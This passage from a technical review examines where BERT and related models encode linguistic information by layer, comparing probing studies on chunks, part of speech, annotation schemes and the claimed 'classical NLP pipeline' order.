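The disagreement is even sharper over chunks, which are short phrases. Jawahar and colleagues placed them in the lower layers, while Liu and colleagues placed them in the middle ones. Both studies used the same labelled text, from a shared task in 2000, and both tested BERT-base, though Jawahar and colleagues used the uncased version and Liu and colleagues the cased one.

| Layer | Clustering quality (Jawahar and colleagues) | Chunking score of a linear probe (Liu and colleagues) |
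|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 69.86 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 75.56 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 86.64 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 87.70 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 90.64 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 91.21 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 92.29 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 92.64 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 92.11 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 91.95 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 91.30 |
| 11 | 0.16 | 90.71 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 89.38 |

From layer 1 to layer 7, clustering quality halves while the probe's score rises by 17 points. In BERT-large, the probe's score peaks at 93.64 in layer 14.

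Jawahar and colleagues did not train a classifier for this test. They took 3,000 chunks and 500 other stretches of text, and built one vector for each from the vectors of its first and last tokens, together with the product and the difference of the two. They then sorted these vectors into ten groups with k-means, a method that never uses the labels. It looks for groups $C_1, \dots, C_{10}$ whose members lie as close as possible to the group's average $\mu_k$:

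$$\min \sum_{k=1}^{10} \sum_{x \in C_k} \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

They then compared the groups with the true chunk types using normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the types perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

Directions along which the vectors vary more have more influence on k-means clusters, whereas a trained probe can learn to ignore directions that are irrelevant to its task. Suppose the first number in a vector is 1 for noun phrases and −1 for verb phrases, and the second number depends on the topic of the text. The vectors $(1,5)$, $(1,-5)$, $(-1,5)$ and $(-1,-5)$ are then two phrases of each type. Grouping them by topic gives a total squared distance from the group means of 4, and grouping them by phrase type gives 100. With two groups, k-means therefore sorts by topic and scores 0 on phrase type. A linear probe can classify all four phrases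 correctly from the sign of the first number.

If the second number were 0.5 or −0.5, k-means would sort by phrase type and score 1. Both cases contain the same phrase information and differ only in the amount of other variation. Clustering quality in BERT could likewise fall because the vectors vary increasingly with other things, without losing any information about chunks. Jawahar and colleagues describe phrase information as becoming "diluted" in the higher layers, which fits this reading quite well.

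The tasks differ too. Jawahar and colleagues start from phrases whose boundaries are already known and test only whether phrases of the same type resemble each other. The first word is often enough for that, since many noun phrases start with "the" and layer 1 still represents individual words clearly. Liu and colleagues' probe uses one word's vector to classify the word as beginning a chunk, continuing one or lying outside any chunk. "Keys" begins a chunk in "keys open doors" but continues one in "the keys open doors", so the probe needs information about the preceding word. BERT has to bring that information into the vector through attention, which may explain the 11-point jump from layer 1 to layer 2.

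Liu and colleagues' results are the relevant ones for finding chunks with a trained classifier. The clustering results are evidence that chunk type accounts for more of the similarity between phrases in the lower layers than in the higher ones, but they do not show that a classifier would predict chunk type best from the lower layers.

### Removing part of speech

Accurate tagging does not establish that BERT uses part of speech to predict words. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT-base uncased by removing part of speech from the vectors and measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word. It removed the information with iterative nullspace projection, which Lasri and colleagues later used for grammatical number. In a control, it instead removed the same number of directions at random.

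The study's first experiment altered only the output of the final layer. The study tested visible words, which BERT only has to reproduce, and masked words, which it has to infer. The coarse tag set has 12 tags and the fine one has 45.

| Test | Unchanged (%) | Random directions removed (%) | Part of speech removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible words, coarse tags | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Visible words, fine tags | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
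| Masked words, coarse tags | 56.98 | 54.55 | 33.28 |
| Masked words, fine tags | 56.98 | 24.69 | 6.01 |

Removing the coarse tags harmed BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the predictions depend on those tags. The results for fine tags are harder to interpret. Erasing them meant removing 585 of the 768 dimensions for visible words and 675 for masked ones, and removing that many at random also ruins most predictions.

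The damage also varied by part of speech. For masked words, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". The surrounding words reveal a lot about a noun's meaning, which may be why BERT can often still predict the right noun without its part of speech.

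Elazar and colleagues then removed the coarse tags from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. For masked words, the loss was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12. For visible words, it was greatest at layer 11 (40.99 points), even though an ordinary probe could read the tags from every layer with more than 80% accuracy. They note that this contrasts with the account that BERT processes part of speech early.

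The contrast is weaker than it looks, because later layers can restore some of the removed information. For visible words, Elazar and colleagues trained new probes on the layers above each removal. When they had removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, these probes scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal. After removals from higher layers, they scored 17 to 46 points below normal. A removal at layer 11 leaves only one layer to restore the information, so it would do more harm than a removal at layer 3 even if BERT used part of speech equally at both.

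For masked words, early removal was harder to undo, so repair by later layers does not explain these results. After Elazar and colleagues removed the tags from layer 2, probes on the later layers scored only 33 to 42%, when always guessing the most common tag would give 32%. A visible word's vector still holds the word itself, from which later layers can presumably work out the part of speech again. At a masked position, BERT has only the context, and losing what it has gathered by layer 2 or 3 seems to be hard to make up for. Ordinary probes could read the part of speech of masked words accurately only towards the last layers, so removal hurts most well before the layers where the tags are easiest to read.

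Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes between visible and masked words, because the method removes a different number of directions in each case. The method also leaves in place any information that a linear classifier cannot detect, and it removes anything correlated with the information it targets.

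## Why the reported best layers differ

Studies that disagree about BERT's layers usually differ in several ways at once. The table lists the choices behind the main results. Where a study tested both BERT-base and BERT-large, the BERT-base result comes first.

| Property | Study | Model | Vector read | Labels | Probe and measure | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word position | Lin and colleagues | base uncased | one token | position, 2 to 9 | perceptron, accuracy | 0 to 3 |
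| Swapped words | Jawahar and colleagues | base uncased | [CLS] | intact or swapped | classifier, accuracy | 9 |
| Swapped words | Mohebbi and colleagues | base uncased | average of tokens | intact or swapped | classifier, accuracy | 7 to 10 |
| Tree distance | Hewitt and Manning | base and large cased | pairs of tokens | Penn Treebank | structural probe, links found | 7; 15 |
| Sentence tree depth | Jawahar and colleagues | base uncased | [CLS] | automatic parses | classifier, accuracy | 6 |
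| Links between words | Liu, Gardner and colleagues | base and large cased | two tokens | Penn Treebank | linear, accuracy | 9; 17 |
| Agreement | Jawahar and colleagues | base uncased | masked verb | singular or plural | classifier, accuracy | 8 or 9 |
| Part of speech | Tenney and colleagues | base and large uncased | one token, several layers | OntoNotes | small network, expected layer | earliest of eight tasks |
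| Part of speech | Liu, Gardner and colleagues | base and large cased | last piece of a word | Penn Treebank | linear, accuracy | 6; 13 and 14 |
| Chunks | Jawahar and colleagues | base uncased | first and last token | chunk type | k-means, match with types | 1 |
| Chunks | Liu, Gardner and colleagues | base and large cased | last piece of a word | chunk type and boundary | linear, chunking score | 7; 14 |

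The studies by Hewitt and Manning and by Liu, Gardner and colleagues used cased models, and the others in the table used uncased ones. In the best-known conflicts, over part of speech and chunks, the studies therefore differ in casing as well as method. None of these studies varied casing alone, so their results can't show how much it matters. Differences between training runs are probably a smaller worry, since Hao and Linzen's agreement results held up across many runs.

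Differences in model size are easier to correct for. In the results of Liu, Gardner and colleagues, the best layer for chunks is 58% of the way up both BERT-base and BERT-large. The best layer for links is 75% of the way up BERT-base and 71% of the way up BERT-large. Relative height therefore carries over fairly well between the two sizes, but layer number does not, because layer 9 is three quarters of the way up BERT-base and just over a third of the way up BERT-large.

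### The vector read

Mohebbi and colleagues used the same model, sentences and recommended classifier settings as Jawahar and colleagues, but averaged the token vectors instead of reading [CLS]. Averaging improved bigram shift scores considerably in the lower layers. It raised object number scores by 3 to 7 points at every layer, but improved tense scores only in the first four layers. On coordination inversion, the task of detecting swapped clauses, averaging scored higher up to layer 6, but [CLS] scored higher from layer 8 on, by up to 4 points.

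The difference probably depends on which tokens hold the relevant information. Swapping the clauses of "the glass broke and i cut myself" gives "i cut myself and the glass broke", which is grammatical but puts the events in an odd order. When Mohebbi and colleagues compared each token's vector before and after such swaps, the vector for "and" or "but" changed considerably and the others barely changed. Averaging over the whole sentence dilutes a change in one token, which may be why [CLS] has the advantage in the upper layers.

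For tense, the tokens that contributed most to the probe's answer were verb endings such as "##ed" and "##s". For object number, they were "##s" and the articles "a" and "an". The piece "##s" can mark either a plural noun or a present-tense verb. BERT starts from the same word-piece embedding for both, but in the higher layers the vectors for "##s" form two separate groups, one for each use. Mohebbi and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on a tenth of the data. The new token scores had an average correlation of 0.60 to 0.84 with the original ones, depending on the task, so the pattern does not depend on one large training set.

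Researchers who probe single words must make a similar choice when the tokenizer splits a word. Liu, Gardner and colleagues used the last piece, while Hewitt and Manning averaged all the pieces. The last piece of "flightless" is a typical adjective ending, but the first piece looks like a noun. A part-of-speech probe trained on last pieces may therefore score higher at layer 0 and gain less from context.

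### The annotation scheme

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) tested whether the labelling scheme affects which layers a probe uses. They chose semantic roles because the same sentences already had labels from three schemes. PropBank numbers the participants in an event and uses the same few labels for every verb. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent, and sorts verbs into classes. FrameNet has separate roles for each type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller. The English data had 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels.

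The model was multilingual BERT, with 12 layers. The probe was linear and learned one set of mixing weights for the verb and another for the participant, so that the two could draw on different layers. To compare tasks, Kuznetsov and Gurevych treated each set of mixing weights as a probability distribution over layers and calculated the divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{\ell} p^{(\ell)} \log \frac{p^{(\ell)}}{q^{(\ell)}}$$

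This is 0 when two tasks use the layers in exactly the same proportions.

For the participant, the probe relied on roughly the same layers under all three schemes as it did for dependency labels. For the verb, this was true only of PropBank. With VerbNet and FrameNet, the probe relied on lower layers, which other probes used to identify the word itself. This makes sense because the roles in those two schemes depend on which group the verb belongs to.

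German PropBank uses the same numbered labels as the English version, but its developers converted them from FrameNet annotation, and each number has a consistent meaning only within one type of situation. The probe's weights for the German verbs resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet, so the English and German PropBank data pointed to different layers.

This evidence is limited because the schemes differ in their number of labels as well as in their theory, and because mixing weights are an imperfect guide to where information is. Kuznetsov and Gurevych left open whether the effect extends beyond semantic roles. It could well affect tree depth, since a word's depth can depend on how the scheme attaches prepositions.

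Labels can also be wrong. Mohebbi and colleagues left out the subject number task because they found many singular names ending in "s" labelled as plural, as in "Zeus is the child of Cronus and Rhea". A probe that correctly treats Zeus as singular is marked wrong, so such errors could lower the scores of the layers that represent number best.

### The pretrained model

Fayyaz and colleagues applied one probing method to the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet learned to predict words in many orders, and ELECTRA learned to detect replaced words. The table gives their results for dependency labels, where higher compression means a probe can learn the labels more easily. The last column is derived from their published scores for each layer.

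| Model | Best layer | Compression at best layer | Compression at layer 12 | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 6 | 14.13 | 7.26 | 6.1 |
| BERT | 8 | 15.25 | 11.06 | 6.5 |
| ELECTRA | 8 | 16.15 | 13.62 | 6.7 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is in lower layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in higher layers in ELECTRA. For dependency labels, both measures support the claim about XLNet, but only the centre of gravity supports the claim about ELECTRA. It is higher in ELECTRA because the top layers lose less of this information. For named entities, the best layer is lower in ELECTRA (6) than in BERT (9), though ELECTRA's scores are nearly level from layer 5 to layer 8.

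Fine-tuning can also change which layer is best. After Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its best layer for dependency labels moved from 8 to 7, and its compression at layer 12 fell from 11.06 to 9.76. The one-layer shift is small, but it means that results from a fine-tuned BERT may not apply to the original.

### The kind of word

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT’s Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, used no probe. They masked 55,590 tokens of English web reviews one at a time and passed the vector at the masked position from each layer of BERT-base uncased straight to BERT's own word-prediction network. For each layer, they counted how often the predicted word was the original and how often it at least had the same part of speech.

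Tenney and colleagues' formula gave an expected layer of 3.68 for the right part of speech and 5.22 for the right word. If improvement were spread evenly over the 12 layers, the expected layer would be 6.5. When "garage" was masked in "they fixed my garage doors", the leading guesses at layer 3 included "own" and "new", and the top two at layer 12 were "car" and "garage". The results broadly support the order that probing studies found, and the method did not add a classifier that could have learned the task by itself.

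The averages combine word classes with very different expected layers. The expected layer for the right part of speech ranged from 1.80 for particles, such as "to" before a verb, to 6.68 for proper nouns. For the right word, it ranged from 2.08 for particles to 8.05 for proper nouns. The expected layer can also vary within a class. It was 6.34 for subject pronouns such as "we" and 8.19 for object pronouns such as "us". A text with many names would therefore give a higher average than one with few, even with the same model and method.

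Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge that BERT's prediction network was trained only on the final layer's output. A wrong prediction from layer 4 may mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form the network cannot use. Their automatic tagger may also introduce errors by giving an ill-fitting word the part of speech expected from the surrounding sentence.

### Flat curves

A best layer is informative only if it scores clearly higher than neighbouring layers. For each SentEval task, the next table lists the best layer in Jawahar and colleagues' [CLS] results and every layer within one percentage point of it. The last column gives the best layers for Mohebbi and colleagues' averaged token vectors. Mohebbi and colleagues rounded their scores to whole points and tested only some of the tasks.

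| Task | Best layer, [CLS] | Layers within one point | Best layers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Word content | 4 | 4 and 5 | – |
| Tree depth | 6 | 2, 5 and 6 | – |
| Top constituents | 7 | 6 to 9 | – |
| Bigram shift | 9 | 9 to 12 | 7 to 10 |
| Tense | 9 | 5 to 12 | 4 to 12 |
| Subject number | 6 | 6 to 10 | – |
| Object number | 7 | 4 to 9 | 5 to 7 |
| Odd man out | 12 | 11 and 12 | – |
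| Coordination inversion | 9 | 9 and 10 | 9 |

Tense is the extreme case, with accuracy staying between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 12. With 10,000 test sentences, each score has a standard error of 0.3 points, so another test set or random seed could easily move the peak to a different one of these layers. Reporting that tense is "best at layer 9" is therefore accurate but almost uninformative about BERT.

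Other tasks have real peaks. Sentence length and word content are clearly easiest to probe in the lower layers, and odd man out is easiest at the top. The order of tasks by best layer can therefore hold even though many individual best layers are unreliable.

### Testing the order of the tasks

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues compared BERT to older language software, which identified parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then meaning. Jawahar and colleagues described a similar progression from surface features to sentence structure to meaning. Niu and colleagues tested both claims statistically.

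For the SentEval results, they ranked the ten tasks by best layer and compared this with the ranking surface, syntax, semantics. Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which for rankings with ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of tasks that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Of the $n_0$ pairs in total, $n_1$ are tied in one ranking and $n_2$ in the other.

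The correlation was 0.596 for all ten tasks, but only 0.269 for the eight syntactic and semantic ones. The smaller figure can be reproduced from the 15 pairings of a syntactic with a semantic task. The semantic task peaks at a higher layer in 8 pairings, at a lower layer in 3, and at the same layer in 4, which gives $(8-3)/\sqrt{15 \times 23} = 0.269$. Niu and colleagues also tried giving every task a different layer, chosen to maximize the product of the ten accuracies, and the correlations fell to 0.455 and 0.049. They concluded that only the surface tasks are distinguishable by layer.

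The conclusion depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic. A reviewer objected that tense, subject number and object number are arguably matters of grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed in a footnote but kept the original categories. Moving those three tasks to the syntactic group raises the correlation from 0.269 to about 0.60. The higher figure does not prove there is a pipeline, since only two semantic tasks remain, but the change shows that eight tasks with debatable labels are too few to rule one out.

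In Tenney and colleagues' results for BERT-large, the pipeline order of the eight tasks had a correlation of 0.933 with the expected layer but only 0.319 with the centre of gravity. The second correlation could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.44$).

Niu and colleagues reject the high correlation as evidence of a pipeline, because the order also correlates strongly with how evenly the improvements are spread over the layers ($r = -0.869$ with a measure of unevenness). The largest single improvement came within the first four layers in every task, and at the first layer in six of the eight. For the most semantic tasks, the remaining improvements were scattered over the whole network.

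Spreading a task's improvement over more layers can by itself raise the expected layer. Suppose all the improvement on one task comes at layer 2 of BERT-large, which gives an expected layer of 2. On another task, half the improvement comes at layer 2 and the other half is spread evenly over all 24 layers. The average of 1 to 24 is 12.5, so the expected layer is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 12.5 = 7.25$, even though layer 7 contributes no more than any other layer. Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

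This is a good objection to placing semantics at a particular upper layer, but it weakens the average ordering less. If improvements on semantic tasks are spread more evenly across layers, the later layers still contribute a larger share to those tasks than to part of speech, and the expected layer was mainly meant to describe that difference. Tenney and colleagues also found roughly the same order in both sizes of BERT, and Aoyama and Schneider found that part of speech came before word identity without training a probe.

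### A probe over layers and tokens

Niu and colleagues then built a probe of their own, called GridLoc, which chooses both which tokens and which layers to read. It works in two steps. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the sentence's vectors and assigns every token a weight, and the probe takes the weighted sum:

$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(w_{\text{token}} \cdot \mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad \hat{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_i a_i^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

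It then weights the resulting layer vectors in the same way and passes their sum to a classifier:

$$b = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{h}^{(1)}, \dots, w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{h}^{(L)}\right), \qquad \tilde{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} b^{(\ell)} \hat{h}^{(\ell)}$$

Unlike Tenney and colleagues' mixing weights, which are the same for every sentence, these weights can change from one sentence to the next.

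The team ran GridLoc on the ten SentEval tasks with BERT-base uncased, using 20 random seeds for the probe and saving its state after each of 30 passes through the training data. Over all 600 saved states per task, the correlation with the pipeline order was 0.503, and it fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. These figures match the earlier ones, but the saved states come from only 20 runs on the same ten tasks, so they are not independent results. Some were also saved when the probe had barely begun to learn. In the one run the paper illustrates, the layer weights settled only after about 15 passes.

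The layer that received the most weight varied between sentences. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense, and was at least one layer for six of the ten tasks. It also depended on the seed. On bigram shift, it was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the probe trained with the first seed often gave the most weight to layer 12. The best layer from a single run may therefore reflect that run's starting weights.

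The choice of token was much more stable. On nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc usually concentrated on the same token at every layer, such as the verb for tense or the two swapped words for bigram shift. For tree depth, it concentrated on different parts of speech at different layers. On average, prepositions received their greatest weight at layer 3.19 and nouns at layer 7.33. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against a pipeline, because a pipeline would handle all parts of speech at a single stage.

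For the four word classes that both papers report, these layers come in the same order as Aoyama and Schneider's expected layers for predicting the right word:

| Word class | Layer of greatest weight, tree depth | Expected layer, right word | Expected layer, right part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 3.19 | 5.01 | 3.16 |
| Verbs | 5.03 | 6.73 | 3.96 |
| Pronouns | 6.68 | 6.76 | 3.91 |
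| Nouns | 7.33 | 7.53 | 3.98 |

Two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24, so the match is only suggestive. It fits the idea that BERT identifies common grammatical words in earlier layers than nouns.

However, the result for tree depth proves less than Niu and colleagues suggest. They argue that the probe must have found part-of-speech information in BERT, because the training labels contained none. But a probe can recognise "to" and "of" as individual words, without any general category of preposition. Recognising them would help it predict depth, since a prepositional phrase often adds a level to the tree.

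Niu and colleagues' preference for attention weights over accuracy is also open to question. They argue that accuracy mixes up what the vectors contain with how well the classifier generalises, and that attention weights avoid overfitting because they are not the target of training. But training adjusts the weights and the classifier together to reduce the same errors, so the weights can fit accidents of the data too. Researchers also disagree about whether a large weight indicates an important input. Niu and colleagues cite Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) as evidence that it does, and Mohebbi and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that it does not.

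Mohebbi and colleagues identified the same kinds of token using gradient scores, which don't involve attention weights. This independently supports the choice of tokens, but the layer weights have no such confirmation. The figures of 3.19 and 7.33 are also averages of layer numbers, and Niu and colleagues object to Tenney and colleagues' use of such averages.

### The middle layers across 56 studies

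In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntax in Transformer language models. For 56 probing studies, they recorded where in the model syntactic information was easiest to detect. This was most often in the middle layers.

The main results for BERT fit this pattern. In the table of studies, every trained single-layer probe for trees, agreement, part of speech or chunks performed best at a layer between 50% and 75% of the way up the model. The finding is robust partly because "middle" is a coarse label that covers both layer 6 and layer 8. Graichen and colleagues note that the line between middle and upper layers is somewhat subjective and varies between studies. They also stress that most studies describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers, not confined to them.

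The 56 studies are also not independent of one another. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Many of the studies probably also share weaknesses, such as a single random seed or a nearly flat curve across layers. Their agreement is good evidence that probes on BERT-like models tend to do best in the middle layers, but weaker evidence about how language models in general process syntax. Only 19% of the reviewed articles used methods that intervene in the model.

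### Newer work without probes

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) re-examined the pipeline using only the directions and lengths of vectors. For each token in a passage, they calculated the cosine between its vector and every other token's vector, then tested how well these cosines predicted the vectors' lengths. They call a token a "repelling magnet" if the vectors that point the same way as its own tend to be short, and an "attracting" one if those vectors tend to be long.

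In the early layers of BERT and four other models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, the vast majority of grammatical words such as "the" were repelling magnets. The correlation between a token's magnet strength and its status as a grammatical or content word reached about 0.8 and declined in deeper layers. To test whether this matters, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn fine-tuned BERT for two tasks and zeroed the vectors of strong repelling magnets in the early layers and strong attracting magnets in the late layers. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random tokens. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

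| Layer | Part of speech, magnets zeroed (%) | Part of speech, random (%) | Sentiment, magnets zeroed (%) | Sentiment, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 |
| 12 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

They interpret this as support for early syntax and late semantics. Tagging collapses at layer 1, but comparing it with sentiment is not entirely fair, because tagging requires a correct label for every word, including those whose vectors were removed, while sentiment requires only one label for the whole sentence. The late-layer tagging result is also hard to interpret, because accuracy at layers 10 and 11 was 94.9% whether the team removed magnets or random tokens. The tagging model may have had few strong magnets to remove there.

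Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a different pattern in DeepSeek-V3, a far larger and more recent model. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once", as well as paraphrases, which share a meaning but not a structure. For each layer, they measured how similar the two sentences in a pair were in their neighbours among the other sentences, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

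One study represented each sentence by concatenating its last few token vectors. Sentences with the same structure scored above 0.7 at every layer, while paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones. Syntax was therefore prominent throughout the network, and meaning peaked in the middle. However, the structure these sentences shared was a sequence of parts of speech, a fairly shallow kind of syntax that would probably be easy to detect at any layer. Averaging the token vectors instead of concatenating them lowered the scores for shared structure and raised those for shared meaning.
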